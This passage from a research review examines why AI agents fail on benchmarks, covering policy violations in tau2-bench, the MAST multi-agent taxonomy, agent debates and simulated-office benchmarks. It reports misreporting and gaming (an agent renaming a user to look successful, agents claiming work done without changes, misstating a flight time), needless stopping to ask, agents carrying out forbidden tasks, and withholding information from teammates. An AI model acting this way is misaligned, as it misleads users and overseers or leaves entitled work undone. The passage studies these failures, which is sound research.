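A successful run with even one "no" counted as corrupt. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt in both settings. For Kimi-K2-Thinking the share was 38% in the airline and 56% in the shop, and for Mistral-Large-3 it was 78% and 76%. Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi in the shop, 68% to 61%, but a lower one, 16% to 27%, after the researchers removed corrupt successes.

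Some of the violations would matter to a real company. In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to have Gold status. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, and then transferred the case to a human colleague with a note calling the customer a Gold member. The run passed because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. In another run, the agent booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

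The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of them. The judge therefore rarely raised false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so its lower figure could partly reflect leniency toward itself. The measure is strict, since one unanswered question counts as much as an unauthorised refund. Some violations may also come from errors in the benchmark. In the task with the wrongly issued $150 certificate, an agent has to break the policy to match the reference answer.

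In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an automatic checker also found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on tau2-bench. Tests can overlook unwanted changes too. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) shows that some tests in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, still pass when an agent makes the same change twice.

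Mistral breaks a rule in more than three quarters of its successful runs, so finding a broken rule in one of its failed runs does little to explain why that run failed.

### The missing comparison group

To tell whether a mistake is linked to failure, researchers also need to know how often it occurs in successful runs. In an invented set of 100 failed and 100 successful runs, the agent skips a check in 60 of the failed runs and 55 of the successful ones, and it deletes a needed file in 20 failed runs and 2 successful ones. Runs with a deleted file therefore fail 91% of the time, while runs with a skipped check fail 52% of the time, compared with 47% of runs without one. Someone who read only the failed runs would report skipped checks as the bigger problem because they appear there more often.

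Even this comparison can mislead if the failed runs come from harder tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, which might suggest that long runs are a warning sign. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested this on 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failures were longer than its own successes, by 14% to 112%.

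On the 416 problems that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs were longer than failed runs on the same problem, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. This held for 63% of the problems.

Task difficulty can produce this reversal. Suppose an agent always takes 20 steps on an easy problem and 60 on a hard one, and solves 90% of the easy problems but 10% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its failed runs average 56 steps and its successful runs average 24, even though run length is unrelated to success on any given problem.

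Comparing runs on the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but the successful and failed runs then come from different agents, and the better agents may work for longer. To control for both difficulty and differences between agents, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same problem many times. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and problem.

Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more problems, as did those that spent more of their steps testing their work. But these habits may not be the cause, since stronger models may both have them and solve more problems for other reasons. One agent solved 78% of the problems while spending almost no steps on testing.

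The 55 problems that no agent solved offer no successful runs for comparison, so Mehtiyev and Assunção took 12 that needed only a small fix and compared the best agents' attempts with the developers' repairs. They concluded that in 10 cases the agents had shown poor judgement about where or how broadly to change the program, often treating a symptom instead of its source. That may be right, but a test that accepts only the developers' solution would also fail every agent that fixed the problem differently. OpenAI found such tests in more than a third of the problems it audited from the same benchmark.

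## Why do systems of several agents fail?

Systems of several agents fail partly because the agents coordinate badly. One agent may withhold a fact that another needs, or the group may settle too early on a wrong answer. But most of the faults researchers labelled in such systems are ones a single agent can also make, such as repeating steps or skipping a check. Researchers disagree about whether the main problem is the design of these systems or the models inside them. Both matter, and the evidence does not support the common claim that design causes most failures.

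### The systems in the MAST collection

A multi-agent system divides one task among several agents, which usually have different roles and exchange messages. In ChatDev, for example, agents act as the chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester of a software company, and design, write and test a program together. Developers hope that each agent will do better with a smaller job and that the agents will catch one another's mistakes.

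Cemri and colleagues applied MAST, their taxonomy of failures, to 1,642 runs of seven systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies. HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing code, AG2 had agents solve maths problems together, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose systems. The researchers built the seventh from AppWorld, with one agent for each app and a supervisor.

Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the systems worked on different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Some of the tasks were fairly easy. One set involved writing programs such as tic-tac-toe and chess games, which have many published solutions.

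MAST's percentages describe what went wrong in all the runs, including those that reached the right result.

### Fourteen ways to fail

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | The agents ignore a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
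| | Step repetition | The agents needlessly redo steps they have completed | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent forgets recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | The agents restart a discussion for no good reason | 2.2% |
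| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is unclear or missing | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
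| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The agents stop before they have finished | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | The agents check the work but miss an error | 9.1% |

In one case of task derailment, a maths problem said that Courtney had reported an audience of 48 and asked for the audience size according to Courtney. The agents instead worked out how far Courtney had overstated the number and answered 8. In another run, an agent correctly said that a problem about ribbon left out information needed to solve it. Its partner kept telling it to continue, which counts as being unaware of termination conditions.

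The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels, not runs. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of all labels, but it can occur in a much larger share of a given system's runs. When ChatDev ran on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, the researchers' LLM judge found step repetition in 96 of 100 runs.

An earlier version of the paper, from spring 2025, gave the three categories shares of about 42%, 37% and 21%. It drew on far fewer runs than the final version, which added hundreds, many with other models. The shares changed because each system has its own typical faults, and a different mix of systems would change them again. For example, AppWorld's agents often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps.

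MAST uses "misalignment" to mean poor coordination between agents working on the same task, whereas in AI safety the word usually means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The MAST category does not measure how often agents pursue the wrong goal, and it does not cover cheating that spreads from one agent to another.

### The phone agent and the username

One run of the AppWorld system shows how dividing information among agents can cause a failure. The supervisor had the user's account details, and the agent for each app had that app's documentation. To use the phone app, the phone agent needed the supervisor to provide a username in a particular format.

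The phone agent did not tell the supervisor about the format, and the supervisor did not ask about it. The task failed after repeated failed logins. Cemri and colleagues label this information withholding, but the supervisor's behavior also fits their definition of failing to ask for clarification.

A single agent with both the account details and the documentation would not have needed to send this message, so in that sense the design caused the failure. But a better model in the same role might have realised what the supervisor needed to know. Cemri and colleagues see such cases as a failure of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and need. They doubt that standard message formats would solve the problem, because the agents could already communicate but left out the important information.

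An agent may also withhold information that it is able to share. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models as agents that lost nothing by helping others and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The paper also automated one side of the communication to separate a lack of skill from a lack of cooperation, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill.

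### Most of these faults don't need a second agent

Only three of the failure modes in MAST clearly require several agents: withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and stepping outside an assigned role. Together they make up about 4% of MAST's labels. Withholding information, the clearest example of a coordination failure, accounts for less than 1%. Conversation resets and failures to ask for clarification can also happen between one agent and its user, but including them raises the total to only about 13%.

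Reasoning-action mismatch is the most common failure mode under "misalignment between agents", with about two fifths of that category's labels, even though by definition it can happen within a single agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to agents that work alone, and most of the modes still apply with some reinterpretation.

MAST also leaves out many problems that developers meet in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with a broader taxonomy based partly on failures reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In that comparison, 63% of the GitHub failures were of types that MAST doesn't include, although MAST distinguishes coordination problems more finely.

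To find out how many failures come from using several agents, researchers have to compare a team with a single agent on the same tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* makes this comparison for 11 models on puzzles that an agent can solve alone. Agents did worse in pairs than alone, and how much worse depended on the models' capability and how the conversation was structured. Adding four short clauses to the agents' instructions fixed some of the failures, which suggests that those failures did not come from a lack of reasoning ability.

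*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 configurations with the same amount of computation. On tasks where a single agent scored above about 45%, adding agents tended to lower the score. Coordination uses some of the computation, and when a single agent already does well, there is less room for improvement to offset that loss. Agents in a team also share a limit on how much text they can read and write, which can leave each one too little for complicated work with tools.

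### Is the design at fault, or the model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how a system organises its agents, much as a human organisation with capable members can fail badly if its structure is flawed. They therefore conjecture that better models alone will not be enough to prevent these failures. As evidence, they point out that the same model behaves differently in different systems. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer faults than ChatDev in the design and coordination categories, but 1.56 times as many in verification.

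In another of their examples, ChatDev was asked for a version of the word game Wordle. It wrote a program with a fixed list of words, and did so again when the request explicitly ruled that out. The researchers blame the way ChatDev interprets requests, but a model that followed instructions more closely might have obeyed the second request within the same system.

The most direct evidence comes from changing a system while keeping its model the same. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the agents checking the program to look for unusual cases. The success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. The paper's introduction describes this as a simple workflow adjustment, but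 its appendix shows rewritten instructions for several roles.

The test had only 32 tasks, so the gain of 9.4 points means that ChatDev completed 11 tasks instead of 8. In another version, the agents kept revising the program until the agent acting as chief technology officer approved it or they reached a limit. This version completed 13 tasks, a gain of 15.6 points. The paper reports no repeated runs for ChatDev, and a difference of three tasks could easily be chance. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the two changes raised the score from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%.

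A test with AG2 gives firmer results, because the researchers used 200 maths problems and repeated each set-up six times:

| Set-up | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Clearer instructions with a checking step | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New team of solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

Reorganising the team improved GPT-4o's results, but the small gain with GPT-4 was not statistically significant. The clearer instructions worked at least as well with both models. Better design can therefore improve results, but in this case it did not require reorganising the team.

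These experiments also can't show whether a better model would have prevented the same failures. For that, researchers have to keep the system the same and change the model. The paper's appendix includes such a comparison, with 100 runs in each combination. Adding up the five system-design modes gives these totals:

| System | System-design labels with Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) | System-design labels with CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) |
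|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 230 | 361 |
| MetaGPT | 51 | 304 |

When both systems used Qwen, MetaGPT had 78% fewer system-design labels than ChatDev, so the choice of system clearly mattered. But replacing CodeLlama with the much stronger Qwen within MetaGPT also reduced these labels by 83%, so faults classified in MAST as "system design" can disappear when only the model changes.

Later papers often miss this distinction. *ToMAS* (2026) presents MAST as showing that most failures come from specification and coordination rather than from weak models. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) attribute 79% of failures to specification and coordination in the same way, a figure that matches the sum of the first two categories in the earlier version of the MAST paper. They also describe the failure rates of 41% to 87% as rates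 "in production", although the systems were working on benchmark tasks. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which uses MAST to study agents that consult a stronger model, more carefully treats the labels as describing the mix of failures, not their causes.

The models are also old. The main ones were GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and CodeLlama dates from 2023. Today's best models are far more capable, so the shares may have changed considerably.

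Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to compare five ways of organising agents. The agents forecast the answers to 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found no statistically significant difference between any two arrangements. With only 100 questions, though, the test could have missed a modest effect.

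### MAST applied to IT incidents

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses MAST to compare three newer models. The team, which included some of MAST's creators, labelled 310 runs from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents read alerts, logs and measurements to identify the components that caused faults in computer systems. The main score is recall, the share of the true causes that the agent named.

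Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, give more detail on how often each fault occurred in failed and successful runs. The table combines the two sources:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
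| Incorrect verification in successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Runs with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

The best model failed less often, and its failed runs had fewer kinds of fault. Sebin and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B's failures as a cascade in which a small mismatch between reasoning and action leads the agent to stray from its instructions and eventually abandon the task. This is plausible, but a count of faults does not show that one fault caused another.

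All three models were run in the same kind of agent, but the share of runs with lost conversation history ranged from zero to about a quarter. MAST counts this loss as a system-design fault, so the difference again suggests that the model strongly influences "design" faults.

These were also single agents, yet 92% of Kimi K2's failed runs had reasoning-action mismatch, which MAST classifies as misalignment between agents.

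Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure for all three models. Sebin and colleagues therefore recommend preventing agents from declaring an incident solved without outside evidence, such as a cleared alert. They also list incorrect verification as a fault from which agents can recover. It can be both recoverable and a strong predictor of failure because it occurs in many successful runs but is much more common in failed ones. Some of the association may also come from how the fault is defined, because an agent that approves a wrong diagnosis has almost necessarily checked it badly.

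Repeated steps were a poor warning sign of failure. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 59% of its failed runs and 71% of its successful ones. In this kind of work, an agent may have good reason to query the same measurement twice, such as to check whether a service has stabilised.

A fault that predicts failure in one system may not do so in another. Cemri and colleagues found incorrect verification in 25% of ChatDev's failed runs and 20% of its successful ones. They consider withholding information and not knowing when to stop especially serious because these faults appeared only in failed runs. But judging by the percentages, this conclusion is based on about two runs with withheld information and four in which the agents did not know when to stop, across ChatDev and MetaGPT.

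Jha and colleagues also report the share of failures in each of MAST's three categories and 14 modes, and present these figures as results from their own runs. However, the figures match those in the original MAST paper, including the 44.2% for system design. They appear to be reprinted from that paper, so they are not evidence that the same pattern holds for IT incidents.

Their paper does offer strong evidence that design matters. They moved the planning and record-keeping out of the model and into an ordinary program, which asks the model to judge one component at a time. The redesigned system did seven times as well, on average, as the ordinary agents on a score that counts only diagnoses an agent reaches in most of its repeated runs. The redesign also changed how the model receives evidence, so the gain may not come from the division of work alone.

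### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Some multi-agent systems have agents debate a question instead of giving them separate jobs. Cemri and colleagues show how this can fail with an exchange about a painter who has 12 rooms to paint, each taking 7 hours, and has finished 5 of them. One agent said that 14 hours of work remained, while another correctly said 49. The first agent reviewed the other's solution, agreed that it came to 49 hours, and then repeated its own answer of 14.

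Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied such debates on a large scale. They gave teams of three, five or seven agents programming tasks and questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics. In most debates, the agents first answered on their own, then saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. The agents all used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

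Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers analysed the 3,211 that lasted more than one round and found these problems, among others:

- Persistent wrong framing, in 62% of failed debates: the agents kept to a mistaken reading of the question after one of them had offered a correction or a different reading.
- Premature consensus, in 60%: the agents agreed too early, without independently checking the answer.
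- Failed recovery after disagreement, in 20%: the agents noticed that they disagreed but did not settle the matter correctly.

Pitre and colleagues compared the failed debates with 500 successful ones to see which errors distinguished the failures. They excluded programming tasks and adjusted for the mix of subjects, so the figures for failed debates differ slightly from those above.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
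|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Any failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Any error with tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

About 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams recover from their mistakes more often than unsuccessful teams do.

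The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The language model that labelled the failed debates had instructions written for failed debates, while the one that labelled the successful debates was not told the outcome. Some of the definitions also depend on the outcome. For example, agents that disagree and then give the wrong answer have, by definition, failed to recover.

A smaller test avoided these problems by using 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question, and a labeller who did not know which was which. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Failed recovery after disagreement, defined without reference to the final answer, was also split almost evenly. The large gap in the main comparison may therefore come mostly from the labelling, or from failed debates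 having harder questions.

The agents' answers are more reliable evidence because they don't depend on anyone's labels. The majority was wrong at the start in about 61% of debates, and discussion led to the correct answer in about a third of these. When the majority was right at the start, the group ended up with a wrong answer only about 9% of the time. Overall, discussion therefore helped more often than it hurt. On ethics questions, however, it turned a correct majority into a wrong answer in 12% of debates and a wrong majority into a correct answer in only 3%.

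Pitre and colleagues changed one feature of the system at a time and compared results on the same questions. Letting agents retrieve evidence had the largest effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Assigning roles, adding a supervisor and increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams more often overruled a minority that had been right from the start, doing so in 18% of debates with seven agents compared with 11% with three.

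## What goes wrong when agents do office work in a simulated company?

Agents that do office work in simulated companies more often leave part of a job undone than do something plainly wrong. They overlook a request, never open the file they need, skip a follow-up step, or stop to ask a question that nobody will answer. The strongest models of 2026 seldom overlook a request, so most of their failures now happen while they are doing the work. Success rates vary widely between benchmarks. The best model in one simulation completed about 70% of whole workdays, while the best model on another set of office projects fully solved 3%.

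### How researchers build a simulated company

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, simulated a small software company and wrote 175 tasks for its staff, from programming to hiring and accounting. The agent works as an employee, with a browser, a code editor, a command line and access to four internal websites that hold the company's code, documents, project plans and chat.

The agent's colleagues are also language models. Each has a profile with a name, a role and a list of projects, and answers chat messages in character. Some tasks depend on information that only a colleague has. In one, the agent fills in a tax form and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

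Xu and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints worth a set number of points. Programs check most of them by inspecting files, websites and messages, and an LLM judge helps with 51 of the tasks. An agent that finishes only part of a task still earns some credit:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

In one example task worth 8 points, the agent had to close a planning period for a software project. It moved the unfinished jobs to the next period (2 of 2 points) and told the people responsible for them (1 of 1). It then downloaded the project's code but failed to run a script on it (1 of 2). It never shared the summary report (0 of 2) or revised it after feedback (0 of 1). An incomplete task earns half the fraction of points achieved, so the agent scored 0.5 × 4/8 = 0.25. It would have scored 0.44 with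 7 points and 1 with all 8.

The best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. The nine-point difference implies that its failed runs earned only about a quarter of the available points on average. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial tasks, which many people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suspect this is partly because models can train on the abundant code online, while companies keep their administrative records private.

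### The unasked colleague, the pop-up and the renamed user

Xu and colleagues describe three kinds of failure in more detail. In one task, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, but the agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished. Alex also said she was on the frontend team, although she is listed as human resources manager in the company's staff list. Simulated colleagues therefore make mistakes too, but this one didn't matter because the agent only needed her name.

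The second kind of failure involved web pages and depended partly on the scaffold. The company's document site shows a pop-up that visitors have to close. Agents in OpenHands, a scaffold that presents web pages as text, got stuck because they failed to click the "x". Agents in OWL RolePlay, which uses images of the page, had less trouble with the pop-up but more often got lost in complicated pages.

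In the third case, the agent searched the company chat for the person it needed to question, could not find them, and gave another user that person's name. This looks more like an attempt to seem successful than the other two failures do, though it could also be a clumsy workaround after the agent found no other approach.

Xu and colleagues chose these examples because they were common or interesting, and often surprising to a human reader. They give no counts, so the examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

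### Work the agent has to find for itself

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) provides counts. Its simulated company produces six months of emails, chats, documents and business records. Nobody tells the agent what to do, so it reads one employee's workspace on a given date and lists the tasks the employee still has to do. It then carries out each real task on its list in a separate session.

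AutoBuddy-Bench's simulator generates the company's events, then works out the correct result of each task from them. In one example, an engineer has to recommend one of three AI training runs, and a company rule allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. The run with the best result used more data than the others, so the correct choice is one of the other two. The benchmark grades what the agent changed in the workspace and mostly disregards what it reported.

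Seventeen models each attempted the same 120 tasks three times. Altogether, they never found 907 tasks, and they failed to earn full credit on 2,483 of the 4,943 tasks that they found and attempted. Combining these figures gives the following breakdown:

| What happened | Share of tasks without full credit |
|---|---|
| The agent never found the task | 27% |
| It stopped to ask a question or said it was blocked | 26% |
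| It worked on the right thing, but the content was wrong or incomplete | 22% |
| It used the wrong record, audience or channel | 15% |
| It reported the work done without making a change that counted | 8% |
| It misjudged whether a question had an answer, or used the wrong format | 3% |

Each attempted task has only one label, and stopping to ask takes priority over the labels below it in the table, so an agent that edited the wrong record and then asked a question counts only as having stopped to ask. More than half of the failed attempts still earned partial credit.

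The average combines weak and strong models, which lost credit for very different reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the seventeen, missed about 60 of the 120 tasks each time, which accounts for 65% of the credit it lost. The five strongest models missed only three to nine tasks. They lost more credit through wrong or incomplete content and through stopping to ask. Some of their errors were small but consequential. Claude Opus 5.5 shared a document with one colleague but not with the three outside contacts who needed it. GPT-5.6 Sol made a correct list of failed computing jobs but sent it by chat when the request was for an email.

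GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception. It found almost every task, more than any other model, but stopped to ask in 41% of its attempts and finished seventh overall. The older GPT-5.6 Sol stopped to ask in 11%. Many of these questions arose when the agent thought two same-day requests about the same customer account conflicted.

Some of these questions arguably shouldn't count as failures. In the simulation, agents have permission in advance for every change and nobody to answer them, so asking a question always loses credit. In a real office, a colleague might answer in a minute. But some of the questions were clearly unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material every time it had to summarise a list of risks, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on all nine attempts at the same tasks.

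Agents also listed 1,663 tasks that the employee did not need to do. In 60% of these cases someone had already answered the request, and in 28% the request was for a colleague. These errors barely affect the overall score, because only the 120 real tasks count towards it. Grok 4.7 reopened 68 finished requests per round of 120 tasks and still ranked fourth. Such errors might matter more to a company that used the model, since its customers and staff could receive the same answer twice.

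### Finding the right files

Most office benchmarks give the agent files already selected for the task. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this selection helps. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records a real one had donated, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events there.

Three models attempted each task under two conditions. In one, the agent could open everything an employee in that position could see, which for some positions meant 775 files. In the other, it received only the files one of the experts had picked, usually about nine. The instructions and grading were the same in both.

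| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Grading criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |

Once agents had found the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions. The extra failures therefore came from not finding it, and there is little sign that irrelevant files confused agents that had found the evidence.

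The choice of files can also change what researchers identify as the main cause of failure, even when they study the same models on the same tasks. When agents had access to all the files, they had not found the evidence for about three fifths of the criteria they failed. When experts had selected the files beforehand, that share was about a third.

Eight tasks are a small sample, and on one of them agents did worse with the experts' files. The experts also disagreed about which files to include. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate by an average of 6.6 percentage points.

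### Changing records in company databases

In other simulations, the agent changes business records through software tools. One of these, *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), has 512 tools, 164 linked database tables and 1,150 tasks in areas such as customer service, human resources and IT support. Experts wrote the tasks and the checks on the final state of the databases.

In one task, the agent must attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. Company policy requires the label "suggested" on any article found by automated search. The agent found the article that way but labelled it "resolution". It also did not send the email because it had no address, although it could have found one by following the links from the case to the customer's contact record.

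Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 37.4% of tasks. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported 51% for Claude Fable 5 on an adapted version of the benchmark with a different scaffold. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but both models left about half or more of the work unfinished.

The average success rate of the proprietary models fell from about 35% on tasks that took an expert four steps to under 20% on tasks that took sixteen. Adding up to 15 irrelevant tools did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, so choosing among many tools does not seem to be the difficulty. But weaker models did considerably better when given plans written by human experts.

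Malay and colleagues also read runs in which the agent had made some progress before failing. They describe four recurring problems, again without counts:

- The agent creates a record without first looking up what it should link to. For example, it adds a human resources topic that belongs to no category.
- It changes a record but leaves out the further changes that company policy then requires.
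- It uses an identifier that it has not checked, and so may act on the wrong item.
- It declares the task complete before doing all the steps.

An agent can make the first two mistakes and still produce something that looks finished. The new topic exists, and a reviewer has to check the linked records to see that something is missing.

Thirty of the 1,150 tasks were impossible, for example because a policy forbade the request or the necessary tool did not exist. Agents should have declined these tasks and left the databases unchanged, but they often went ahead. GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting did best, responding correctly in 53.9% of cases. It averaged only 21.9% across the benchmark, so some of its success may come from doing less in general. Training models to be more cautious could reduce these errors but worsen the opposite problem, seen in AutoBuddy-Bench, where GPT-6.1 Sol often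 stopped when it should have continued.

### When an almost complete answer fails

ShellBench's tasks are personal errands, but they involve messy files much like those in an office. Most of the tasks have a list of criteria, and a run passes only if it meets all of them.

In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its choice. Ewington-Pitsos reports that 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Of the rest, 331 failed only because they did not name all the required files, and they received the same mark as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant.

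The scaffold influenced this failure. GPT-6.1 Sol failed solely because of the file names in eight of nine attempts in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, but in one of nine in OpenClaw. Faisal (2026) reports in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that omissions of this kind, in which the agent had the right information but left part of the job undone, caused 51% of failures across the benchmark.

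Some failures were more serious. In 40.3% of attempts to reconcile freight bills, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Overall, 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion, including about a tenth of those that got everything else right. These figures also partly measure completeness, since the most frequently failed safety criterion in the public tasks requires a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that doesn't mention the child fails it.

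The grading adds some uncertainty, because a single wrong verdict is enough to fail an otherwise good run. When human annotators checked a sample of the LLM judge's decisions, they agreed with only 64 of its 80 "fail" verdicts.

ShellBench also shows how much an agent's success depends on luck. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of individual attempts. In sets of three attempts at the same task under the same conditions, it passed at least once 75.1% of the time and all three times 48.8% of the time. About a third of its failed attempts were therefore at tasks that it completed on another try, so inability to do the task can't fully explain those failures.

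An agent that misses a single criterion may have missed something important. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 406 tasks from simulated organisations, using criteria that experts had helped to rate by importance. GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4% of the tasks and failed about 104. It missed at least one critical requirement in 84 tasks, so most of its failures were serious.

Strict grading gives very different results on harder material. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, gives agents projects that span several weeks and thousands of files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

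### A full day of work and many tasks at once

A real employee also has to handle several duties at once. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates this with 56 companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent handles routine duties and a project that involves several departments, parts of which only colleagues can do. New events during the day may change what is most urgent.

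An agent solves a workday only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited, such as breaking a handbook rule. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

The large gap between the leaders and the rest may come from fairly small differences in reliability. Suppose a day contained 20 duties. An agent that completed each one 98% of the time would finish them all on about 67% of days, while one that completed each 90% of the time would do so on about 12%. The score for a whole day is useful to an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it doesn't show whether a failed day had one mistake or ten.

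Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* examines how workload affects agents. Researchers gave agents many office tasks within a five-hour session, and each task had 10 to 30 interdependent steps. As the number of tasks rose from 12 to 46, the completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7%.

Microsoft attributes the decline partly to memory. An agent can't keep the details of many active tasks available at once, and information from one task can interfere with another. Part of the lower completion rate may also reflect a lack of time, since the agents finished more tasks under the heavier load, four of 46 (8.7%) compared with two of 12 (16.7%).

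### Work that a paying client would accept

Programs and language models grade almost all the work in these simulations, but the Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators. Its projects are real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, collected by the Center for AI Safety (a US research nonprofit) and Scale Labs. The evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

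The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was released. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Only part of the increase came from better models. The newer ones also had better scaffolds, including a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision, since the evaluators had found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

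Some of the rejected work was poorly crafted, and some lacked substance. Claude Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked convincing at first, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom, build a 3D model of it and produce realistic pictures from the model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, and its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail.

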